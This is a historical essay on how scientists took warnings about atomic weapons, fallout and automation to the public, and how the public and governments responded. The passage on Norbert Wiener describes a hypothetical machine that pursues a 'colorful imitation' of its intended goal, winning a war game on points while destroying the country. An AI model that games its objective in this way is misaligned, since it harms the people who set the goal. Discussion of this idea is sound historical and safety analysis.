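# Public warnings about dangerous technology: how scientists have used magazines and op-eds, and how the public and governments responded, 1945–2026

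## How technical warnings reach the public

A public warning is a claim, addressed to people outside a field, that a technology may cause serious harm unless somebody acts. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb issued such warnings from 1945. Biologists, atmospheric chemists and, most recently, AI researchers have since done the same for the technologies they knew. Most readers cannot test the claim, so they judge it by who makes it, where it appears, and how they suppose it was checked. How much it was actually checked depends a great deal on how it reached them.

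### Routes to an audience

Many technical worries first appear in a journal paper. A gatekeeper is the editor or producer who decides whether a claim reaches an audience and in what form. At a journal, this is an editor who sends the manuscript to a few other specialists for peer review. The reviewers judge whether the methods support the conclusions, but they seldom repeat the work, and a false alarm can get past them. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. Great public concern followed, as Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. A journal's readers are mostly other specialists, plus reporters who watch the major journals for stories.

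Some scientists have used journals to address the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, issued a warning to humanity about the environment in 1992. A team of scientists published a second in 2017, signed by more than 15,000 scholars. Researchers in various disciplines then began writing their own "Scientists' Warning" papers. Tomlinson, Torrance and Ripple (2023), in *Scientists' Warning on Technology*, counted 39 in print and more than 50 in preparation.

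Magazines reach general readers and give writers far more room. An essay can run to many thousands of words, and a longer work can be serialized over several issues, as *The New Yorker* did in 1962 with *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides. The magazine's editor decides what to publish, and at some magazines a fact-checker also reviews the text. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018) describes a "magazine model" in which someone who had no part in the reporting checks each claim line by line against the writer's sources and sometimes interviews those sources again. *Discover* allowed up to 25 hours to check a 3,100-word feature. In the "newspaper model", the reporter is responsible for the facts, and editors question anything that sounds wrong, which several of them called a "sniff test".

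Full fact-checking is less common than its reputation suggests. Among the 79 outlets whose editors answered Borel's survey, 34 percent used designated checkers and 15 percent used copy editors, while most of the rest left checking to writers and editors. About a third had no formal procedure, according to the Knight Science Journalism Program (2018), which coordinated the study. Print and digital outlets hardly differed, but long features got more checking than short news items.

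*The New Yorker* began fact-checking after its 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay had so many errors that her mother threatened a libel suit (Dickey, *The Rise and Fall of Facts*, 2019). Its checkers now review every word, including poems and captions, according to *Columbia Journalism Review* (2020). But Dickey points out that an article can pass a flawless check and still reach a wrong conclusion. A checker who works only from the writer's sources will miss the studies the writer left out, and 87 percent of the checkers in Borel's survey had no science degree. These limits matter for technical warnings, because the names and dates are usually right and the dispute is over what the evidence implies.

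An op-ed is a signed opinion article in a newspaper or magazine by someone not on its staff, named for its place in print opposite the editorial page. *The New York Times* did not open its op-ed page until 21 September 1970, so the atomic scientists of 1945 could not have used it. Kathleen Kingsbury, the paper's opinion editor, gave that date in a 2021 note on renaming the articles "guest essays". The blogger Tony (2021) reproduced the note in full in *The New York Times to Drop the Term "Op-Ed" for "Guest Essay"*.

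Opinion editors at The New York Times choose which guest essays it publishes. Under the rules in *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, an essay typically runs 800 to 1,200 words and must not have appeared elsewhere. If the editors accept an essay, its author submits an annotated copy with a source for each factual claim. Staff then examine the evidence, including whether its methodology is sound, and cut any fact they cannot verify. Many news stories are checked less strictly. But this checking works best on facts about the present, and the main claim in a warning is usually a prediction. Other papers require less. The Washington Examiner asks for about 600 words and tells contributors to check their own claims and add links so that its editors can check them too.

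Op-eds reach a large audience, including officials, and draw authority from the writer's name. Readers may now be less able to judge from the byline who wrote the words. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* through an automated detector, which flagged 4.5 percent as at least partly AI-generated, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles from the same papers and period. The authors included Nobel laureates and US senators. The detector can make mistakes, and it cannot show whether a flagged author used AI to draft the argument or to tidy the prose.

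An open letter is a short public statement whose weight comes mainly from the people who sign it. The organisers write the text, recruit signers and decide how carefully to check that each one is real. A newspaper may not accept the letter as a contribution. The New York Times, for example, excludes open letters from its letters page under the rules in *Submit a Letter to The Editor*. Organisers post the text on a website or buy advertising space, and then need reporters to treat the list of names as news. A signature doesn't explain why someone signed, so after a 2023 letter called for a pause in advanced AI development, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signers about their reasons for *Why They're Worried*.

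Specialists can testify before a legislature, a court or an official inquiry. In a legislature, the committee's leaders and staff choose the witnesses. No one peer-reviews the witnesses' claims beforehand, but committee members, sometimes hostile ones, question them, and knowingly lying to the US Congress is a crime. There may be only a few dozen people in the room, but some of them can write legislation, and a famous witness attracts news cameras.

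Social media lets scientists publish warnings without an editor's approval. *Science and the News*, the Norman Lear Center's survey of research on science reporting, notes that these platforms connect scientists directly with audiences, bypassing journalists. A specialist's post may reach forty people or ten million, depending on other users and the platform's ranking software. Fact-checking happens after publication, if at all, and fewer independent groups now do it. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* lists 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024.

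### Attention, belief, policy and truth

Media researchers use three concepts to describe how audiences may respond to a published claim. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. A month of front-page stories about reactors can make nuclear power a leading public concern without changing anyone's opinion of it. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, which can change how people judge it. One article may present a reactor as a source of cheap electricity, while another presents it as an accident risk. Source credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker. Researchers usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness, and have tried to raise or lower each in experiments. An audience may see a chemist employed by a manufacturer as expert but not very trustworthy.

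When people say that a warning "worked", they may mean that many people heard it, that those people believed it, or that a government or company changed its conduct. A warning can easily have some, all or none of these effects, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a chemist writes in a national newspaper that the coolant in a popular home battery gives off poisonous gas in a fire. Two million people read the article, and television news covers it. A month later, a poll finds that only one reader in ten believes the danger is real. The safety ministry still orders a new vent on every battery as a precaution. Five years later, laboratory tests show that the gas breaks down harmlessly within seconds. The chemist's warning drew attention and changed policy, even though it was wrong and few readers believed it. In the same year, an electrician warns in a trade newsletter with 300 subscribers that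 the battery's connector overheats. All 300 believe the warning, but no one else hears of it, the rules stay the same, and the connector causes house fires.

There is some evidence that, in real cases too, the attention a warning receives is a poor guide to whether it is true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971, after the science had settled in many of them. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that sources or journalists had pushed hard were as likely to be valid as those with routine coverage. A warning's origin was a better guide, as alarms that began as reports of ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions held up more often than those from government agents or citizens'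 groups. With only 31 cases, this is a rough guide at best, and the reviewer points out that Carson, who wrote as a journalist and citizen, fits it badly.

It is hard to credit a policy change to a warning, because other events, often accidents, happen in the same years. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that raised concern about a technology, rather than claims people made about one, though activists use such events to press their claims. The list includes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The harm was too small to measure, but no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. Even before the accident, though, regulators had been tightening the rules and utilities had cancelled many planned plants. The list also covers opposition to genetically modified organisms, which rose steeply in many European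 countries between 1996 and 1999, after the mad cow disease scare and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. AI Impacts rates the relevance of both events to the risks of such organisms as low.

### False alarms and the preparedness paradox

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. When people heed a warning and the harm does not occur, onlookers cannot tell from the outcome whether it was a false alarm, because either way they see effort and expense followed by no harm. This is called the preparedness paradox. The standard example is the year 2000 bug. Programmers spent years repairing the date fault in old software, little broke on the day, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary.

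Despite the paradox, an investigator can still answer the question by looking at what happened in places that took no precautions, or by measuring the hazard itself. Acid rain is an example of the second method. Several critics of environmental regulation had listed it as a needless scare. But in 1996 the US government's assessment programme found that sulphur and nitrogen deposition had damaged sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern states, and that the damage might spread if deposition did not fall.

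Hansen and Tickner, who discuss that case, checked 88 alleged false alarms the same way. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later research showed with "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was absent. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four met the definition: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

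The count does not fully support that conclusion. It excludes the 1998 vaccine scare, a false alarm in the ordinary sense that frightened a great many parents, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The confidence rule can also only lower the number of false alarms, since a case with unclear evidence never counts as one. Mazur, whose definition did not require government action, judged 13 of 31 warnings mistaken. Both counts may be accurate under their own definitions.

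False alarms also do harm. Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and a loss of credibility that hampers regulators when the next risk appears. The response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths.

### Which warnings people remember

A historian who starts from well-known warnings may overestimate how much a good magazine essay can change, because these warnings are well known for the attention they received. Warnings that went unnoticed are hard to find, since an engineer's memo that was simply filed away, for example, leaves no press coverage.

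Each existing collection is skewed by how its cases were chosen. The list from AI Impacts includes only events that raised concern, so it leaves out any that nobody remarked on. Mazur's 31 cases came from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, who started with more than 200 episodes in the popular news and narrowed them down without closely following any fixed rule. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings is skewed the opposite way, because in every case a warning existed and no preventive action followed. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and, separately, what the authorities then did. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

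Including ignored and mistaken warnings alongside the celebrated ones removes part of the distortion. These cases show that a claim can fail despite good evidence or spread widely on poor evidence, but they cannot show how often either happens. Mazur found that 18 of 31 warnings (58 percent) were sound, but all 31 had already become public controversies. Nobody has counted all the warnings that specialists have tried to give, including those that editors rejected, so the overall success rate is unknown.

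## The atomic scientists and the press, 1945–1963

The first warnings about the atomic bomb went only to officials. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, worked under military secrecy, so scientists who had doubts about how the government would use it could not go to a newspaper. A few tried to reach the president through the project's chain of command.

### Warnings in secret

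In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan might destroy the trust such an agreement needed. The scientists proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

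Leo Szilard, a physicist on the committee, then tried a moral appeal. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it. Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to an army officer, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

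Secrecy explains much of this failure, since the men who passed on the scientists' criticism of the project were also running it. But the scientists also disagreed with each other. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of public opinion and arms control, reports an informal poll at the Chicago laboratory. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would make Japan surrender, while 46 percent preferred a demonstration on a military target in Japan and 37 percent wanted one in the United States or in front of Japanese officials. Four senior physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised Stimson that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, so officials who wanted to go ahead could cite them in support.

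### The campaign in print

Within weeks of Hiroshima, Manhattan Project scientists were giving speeches, lobbying senators and writing for magazines. They wanted civilians, not the Army, to run atomic energy in the United States, and an international authority to control it worldwide so that no country would build bombs. They based their case to lay readers on three technical claims, set out most fully in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback published in March 1946 with chapters by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Oppenheimer and others. It sold about 100,000 copies.

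The best-known claim was that the United States had no lasting secret. Most of the physics was public, and Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work. In the book, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that several other countries could build one in about five years. Most experts made similar estimates, according to Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, but Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, thought the Soviet Union would need around twenty years. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, with some help from spies.

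The scientists also told readers that there was no adequate defence. In the Second World War, shooting down one bomber in ten was a good result, because no air force could sustain such losses for long. But if even one bomber in ten got through with an atomic bomb, it could destroy the city. A bomb also did not have to come by air. The physicist Edward Condon described American cities where one might be hidden in any room or filing cabinet. No country has since built a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack.

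The remaining claim was that destruction had become cheap. General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the Army Air Forces, calculated for *One World or None* what it cost to destroy a square mile of city, and concluded that atomic bombs made it far too easy. This claim has held up too. But whether rival governments would accept the proposed remedy, handing their atomic plants to an international authority, was a political question on which physicists had no special standing.

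Boyer's *Fallout* (1998), a collection of essays on American nuclear culture, describes how the scientists deliberately tried to prolong the public's fear, in the hope that frightened people would demand international control. The chemist Harold Urey began an article in *Collier's* in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and incidentally give them some science. Editors wanted frightening material too. One at *Reader's Digest* asked Oppenheimer to help with an article on radioactive warfare that would be as sensational as possible while keeping to facts "which are true or which could be true".

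Einstein, the most famous scientist of the time, supported the campaign. In May 1946 *The New York Times* reported his appeal for $200,000 to teach the public about atomic energy, in which he said that the atom had changed everything except the way people think. The paper's magazine published a long interview with him in June. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose pamphlets reached people who did not read political magazines. Boyer found one among the papers of his father, a businessman with little interest in politics, who had underlined passages in it.

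Eugene Rabinowitch, another member of Franck's committee, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded the scientists' own magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in December 1945. For the cover of the June 1947 issue, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight, a time she chose because it looked good on the page. Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet test of 1949. The Doomsday Clock, which represents the *Bulletin*'s opinion and not a measurement, has since reached many people who have never opened the magazine.

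### Hersey's "Hiroshima" and Stimson's reply

Most of these articles described imaginary attacks on American cities. Americans knew much less about what the atomic bombs had done to people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In September 1945, Boyer recounts, *The New York Times* ran two long stories by its science reporter, William Laurence, that dismissed accounts of radiation sickness as Japanese propaganda.

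On 31 August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave an entire issue to "Hiroshima", the reporter John Hersey's account of six survivors from the explosion through the months after it. The editors had first planned to run it over several issues. Hersey made no technical claims and recommended no policy. The issue sold out, a radio network broadcast the text, and the book version became a bestseller.

This alarmed James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had served on the committee that recommended using the bomb. In a letter quoted by Mother Jones, he told Harvey Bundy, a former assistant of Stimson's, that he was "considerably disturbed" by such comment. Conant urged Stimson, by then retired, to answer the critics. Stimson (1947) did so in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, published in the February issue of *Harper's*. He said he had been told an invasion of Japan might cause over a million American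 casualties, and he quoted the physicists' advice that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

Stimson signed the article but wrote little of it. According to History News Network, it drew on a memorandum by Bundy, whose son McGeorge did most of the drafting, and several officials, including Groves, edited the text. Newspapers and magazines reprinted it widely. The government had answered one magazine article with another, and readers, who trusted Stimson, had no way to know how many people with a stake in the decision had worked on the reply.

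The argument was open to challenge. Boyer points out that the government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the bomb, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. Some historians have since questioned the survey's confidence, and they still disagree about what would have happened. But the casualty figure looks weak. Boyer cites a study by Rufus Miles that traced even Truman's lower figure of a quarter of a million to an offhand estimate from early 1945, which officials kept repeating after Japan's position had collapsed.

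It is tempting to credit Stimson with persuading Americans that the bombing was right. Most of them already thought so. In a *Fortune* poll released in November 1945, 53.5 percent said that the United States should have used the two bombs as it did, and another 22.7 percent wished it had quickly used many more. Only 4.5 percent were against any use at all. The article probably mattered more to the educated readers Conant was worried about, since it gave them a reasoned case to repeat. Disapproval has grown since then, but most Americans still support the 1945 attacks, according to CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*

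### What the public believed

Pollsters began asking about the bomb in August 1945, so the scientists' success with the public is unusually easy to check. Jackson (1946) collected the results from the last months of 1945 in *The Quarter's Polls*, and Graham assembled later ones. The table gives a selection, with the questions shortened. The 1945 dates are release dates.

| Date and pollster | Question | Answers | Source |
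|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1945, Gallup | What is the most important problem facing the country in the next year? | Jobs 42%; controlling the atomic bomb 2% | Jackson |
| Oct 1945, Gallup | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Others will 65%; can keep it 22% | Jackson |
| Oct 1945, Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control the secret, or should the United States keep it? | Keep it 71%; UN 17% | Jackson |
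| Nov 1945, NORC | Should the country rely more on making better bombs or on a world organisation to prevent their use? | World organisation 48%; better bombs 43% | Jackson |
| Dec 1945, NORC | In another world war, how much danger is there that atomic bombs would kill most city people? | Very real 83%; slight 10%; none 3% | Jackson |
| Feb 1947, NORC | Would you favour international control if UN inspectors checked every country, including ours? | Favour 67%; oppose 19% | Graham |
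| Feb 1947, NORC | Would you favour it if we had to give the agency all the information it needs? | Favour 40%; oppose 44% | Graham |

People had evidently accepted that the bomb was terrible and that other countries would get it. They still wanted to keep the secret, even though the scientists had told them that hardly any secret existed. Most people favoured inspection when pollsters asked about it, but support fell when they were asked about sharing the secret or handing over information. Graham thinks this framing may have decided the whole debate.

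The best evidence on how people reasoned about the bomb comes from two surveys in June and August 1946, before and after the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A committee under the sociologist Leonard Cottrell arranged the surveys, which combined ordinary polling with long interviews. Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in the same issue that introduced the Doomsday Clock. The Navy wanted to know what the bomb would do to warships, but the public had wilder expectations. *Breath-Holding Before a Blast* (1946), a *Newsweek* report, mentions a man who feared that the explosion would blow a hole in the sea floor and drain the oceans.

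Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, while a third could not say what the United Nations was for. Interviewers asked, "How worried do you think people in this country are about the atomic bomb?" and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only about one in seven of the unworried gave a reason for thinking the bomb was not a threat, such as an American monopoly or a future defence. The rest mostly said there was no use worrying about something they couldn't help, or that it was the government's job. One man, who was picking apples at a dollar a bushel, saw no need to think about it.

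The interviews also show which technical claims people accepted. Hardly anyone believed that other countries would need ten years or more to build a bomb. But well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries had the bomb, while a quarter said that no defence existed. People reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could also invent protection from it. Many who expected other countries to have the bomb soon also said that peace was safer because nobody would dare attack a country that had it, without noticing that the first belief undermined the second.

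Eberhart's figures on the press help explain this. More than half of the public read magazines, but these were mostly digests and weeklies full of fiction, and only a small percentage read the kind that discussed public affairs at length. But people with access to magazines tended to name them as their most trustworthy source on the bomb. Both surveys were done before Hersey's article appeared, so they cannot show its effect.

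### What the campaign won and lost

The scientists quickly won their domestic fight over control of atomic energy. In October 1945 the Army backed a bill that would have given military officers a large part in running it. Wellerstein (2013), on the blog *Restricted Data*, describes how dissatisfied scientists became a formidable lobby and found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator looking for an issue. By the end of the year the bill had lost the support of both Congress and Truman. McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

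It is less clear how much the scientists had won. Boyer writes that the Act created only "the appearance of civilian control". Congress had added a military liaison committee and severe secrecy rules, and the commission mainly made bombs. The scientists also owed their victory more to lobbying than to journalism. They were experts on the subject of the bill, they could explain it to senators in person, and they didn't need any foreign government to agree.

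International control needed Soviet consent. In March 1946 a State Department group proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic facilities. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks had effectively failed by the end of the year. Graham argues that public opinion, along with British pressure, pushed a reluctant administration into negotiating, and that the administration then made a show of it without trying very hard to reach an agreement. In July 1946 only 29 percent of people polled had heard of Baruch's plan.

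Some participants came to think the campaign had done harm. Bohr had objected to the scare stories at the time, and David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that fear was "an unreliable ally". In 1951 Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin* that scientists trying to frighten people into reason had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". Boyer goes further and traces the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War to the terror the scientists had cultivated.

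The polls don't support so strong a claim. In August 1945, before the campaign had properly begun, 73 percent already wanted the United States and Britain to keep the secret of the bomb. After a year of frightening articles, half the public was not worried. Opinion of the Soviet Union did change. By Graham's figures, the share of Americans who expected it to cooperate fell from the high forties during the later war years to the low twenties after February 1947. Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe is a likelier cause than the articles in *Collier's*. Rabinowitch's narrower claim fits the evidence better. He called the public "half-educated" because it had learned how powerful the bomb was but had not accepted the remedy.

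By the late 1940s, many of the scientists were tired and had gone back to research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused to help with weapons work in a 1947 letter, but few of his colleagues followed him. Rubinson's *Redefining Science* describes how scientists who stayed close to government often kept their moral objections to themselves to preserve their influence. When Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, most of the public supported him.

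### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. A blast near the ground sucks up pulverised soil or coral, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb and comes down as fallout. The heavy particles land nearby within hours, while the finest can circle the earth for years. Boyer (1984) writes in *From Activism to Apathy* that ash from the 1954 tests spread over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific. It fell on Marshall Islanders and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat some 85 miles away. The whole crew became ill, and one man died that September.

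The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to reporters in London on 9 July 1955, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race and called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully. It had eleven signers, nearly all of them Nobel laureates, including Einstein, whom Russell had persuaded to sign a few days before Einstein's death. The manifesto was an early public warning of what people now call an existential risk, a danger of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. It did not stop the building of hydrogen bombs, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control in private from 1957.

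Campaigners against testing made a smaller claim, that the tests were already harming people. The chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for a test ban in 1957, and more than 9,000 scientists had signed it by the time he took it to the United Nations in January 1958. He assumed that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small, so a tiny dose to billions of people would cause many cancers and birth defects. The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter answered in *Life* that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Both claims could have been right, since Pauling was counting victims worldwide and Teller and Latter were describing the risk to one person.

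Strontium-90 became the campaign's most effective evidence. The body treats this product of nuclear explosions like calcium, so it passed from grass to cows to milk and settled in children's bones and teeth. In late 1958 a citizens' committee in St. Louis, co-founded by the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. It collected about 300,000 over the next decade. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed more strontium-90 in the teeth of children born later in the 1950s. The survey gave parents evidence from their own children's teeth, so they did not have to rely on what the government told them.

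The popular press covered fallout eagerly. In 1959 *The Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part feature titled "Fallout: The Silent Killer". The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in *The New York Times*, and later ran one showing the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, Boyer reports, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing that the nuclear powers had begun the year before.

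Later research has largely supported the warning. The National Cancer Institute has estimated, with a very wide margin of error, that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause tens of thousands of thyroid cancers among Americans.

### Why the test ban succeeded

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The scientists who warned about the bomb in 1946 got no comparable treaty, although the bomb threatened far more people than fallout did.

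The campaign against nuclear testing had more success than the campaign for international control, partly because it warned of a more immediate danger. In 1946 people told Eberhart's interviewers that the bomb was too remote to worry about. Fallout was in the milk, where scientists outside the government could measure it. The campaigners also asked for less. International control would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and the United States to give up its bombs. A ban on tests in the open air required much smaller concessions from each side, and each could check on the other from a distance because such explosions are hard to hide.

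The treaty also had causes that had little to do with the press. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and both leaders then looked for a way to reduce the danger. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which had no bomb yet, and both Washington and Moscow hoped a treaty would make it harder for new countries to get one. Weapons designers had learned to test underground, so they could accept the treaty and keep working.

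American opinion strongly favoured the pause in testing in 1959, and the United States kept to it until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. American tests began again two weeks later. This sequence suggests that public pressure could restrain the American government for a while, but not the Soviet government. Boyer notes that opposition to testing weakened when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and rose again when they improved, but he still gives public fear a "crucial role" in building pressure for the treaty. Public fear does seem to explain why testing was under discussion at all. The missile crisis better explains why the two sides agreed in 1963, after years of failed talks.

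The treaty ended most of the fallout, but underground tests continued and both countries kept building weapons rapidly. The *Bulletin* moved its clock back to twelve minutes to midnight. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem; by 1965 only 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group then disbanded. Wide public alarm did not return until the early 1980s, when scientists warned that a nuclear war might also cause a nuclear winter.

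## Norbert Wiener and the alarm over automation, 1947–1966

While the atomic scientists were gradually returning to their laboratories, Norbert Wiener was starting his own campaign. Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had spent part of the war working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns, which requires predicting where a plane will be when the shell arrives. This work led him to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. Wiener realised that a computer could control a whole factory in much the same way.

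### A refusal in *The Atlantic*

Wiener first became known to general readers for refusing to share research that would help with guided missiles. A scientist at an aircraft company had asked him for a wartime paper, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would do nothing to protect Americans.

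Wiener admitted that his refusal was a formality, since the company could get the paper from the government with some effort. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but conceded that less scrupulous critics had the stronger argument. Wiener turned down Defense Department grants from then on, and according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), laboratories with military funding then took over much of the field he had founded. An insincere person would have been unlikely to accept such losses, so readers could be fairly sure that Wiener meant what he said, though not that he was right. By 1954 the Army was installing guided missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers.

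### The factory without employees

Wiener worried more about work. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he argued that computers would devalue the human brain, at least for simple decisions, as earlier machines had devalued human muscle. He predicted that the average person would eventually have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy."

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited Wiener to explain his views to the paper's readers. Markel disliked the first draft of the essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), and asked for another. He then wanted to combine the two, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, but Wiener declined. The paper never printed the essay, and a scholar found it in MIT's archives in 2012. In it, Wiener plainly stated the argument he later became known for, that machines will do what people ask and not what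 people ought to ask.

That August Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he explained that a large corporation had asked him for advice on automatic controls. He would have told it to connect a cheap computer to instruments that measured what was happening and to motors that acted on the results, which would lead to "the factory without employees". Wiener expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two if a war took workers away and forced industry to replace them. He had turned the company down, but he knew other people would soon have the same idea. He suggested that the union might make the machines itself and use the profits for workers, or try to suppress the technology. He offered to help with either,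 unpaid.

Reuther telegraphed that he was deeply interested, and the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between them up to 1952, but no joint plan came of it. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a paper on Wiener that attributes this to union leaders' limited view of what was coming. One commenter replies that Wiener did little more than write to two or three of them. The unions turned to more familiar demands. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would make replacing workers with machines less profitable, while the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay.

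### The purpose put into the machine

In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on a different danger, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the common view that, because nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, they can always step in and change what it is doing. His main example was a checkers program at IBM that improved by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen.

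Wiener granted that people may eventually work out why such a machine acts as it does, but possibly long after it has finished. An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory might program it for maximum productivity and go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

If people cannot correct a machine in time, the outcome depends on the instructions they give it at the start. Wiener concluded that people must give the machine the purpose they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was most worried about nuclear war. Programmers could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won the game on points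 but destroyed the country.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer has written.

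### Testing the arguments on checkers

A simplified version of Samuel's program shows how much of each argument is correct. To choose a move, the program looks ahead and scores the positions that might result. Suppose it scores only control of the centre, with a weight of 2, and mobility, with a weight of 1. Move A gains three points of central control and loses one of mobility, so it scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Move B gains two points of mobility and scores 2, so the program plays A. After many games show that mobility matters more for winning, the program changes the weights to 1 for central control and 3 for mobility. Move A now scores 0 and move B scores 6, so it plays B.

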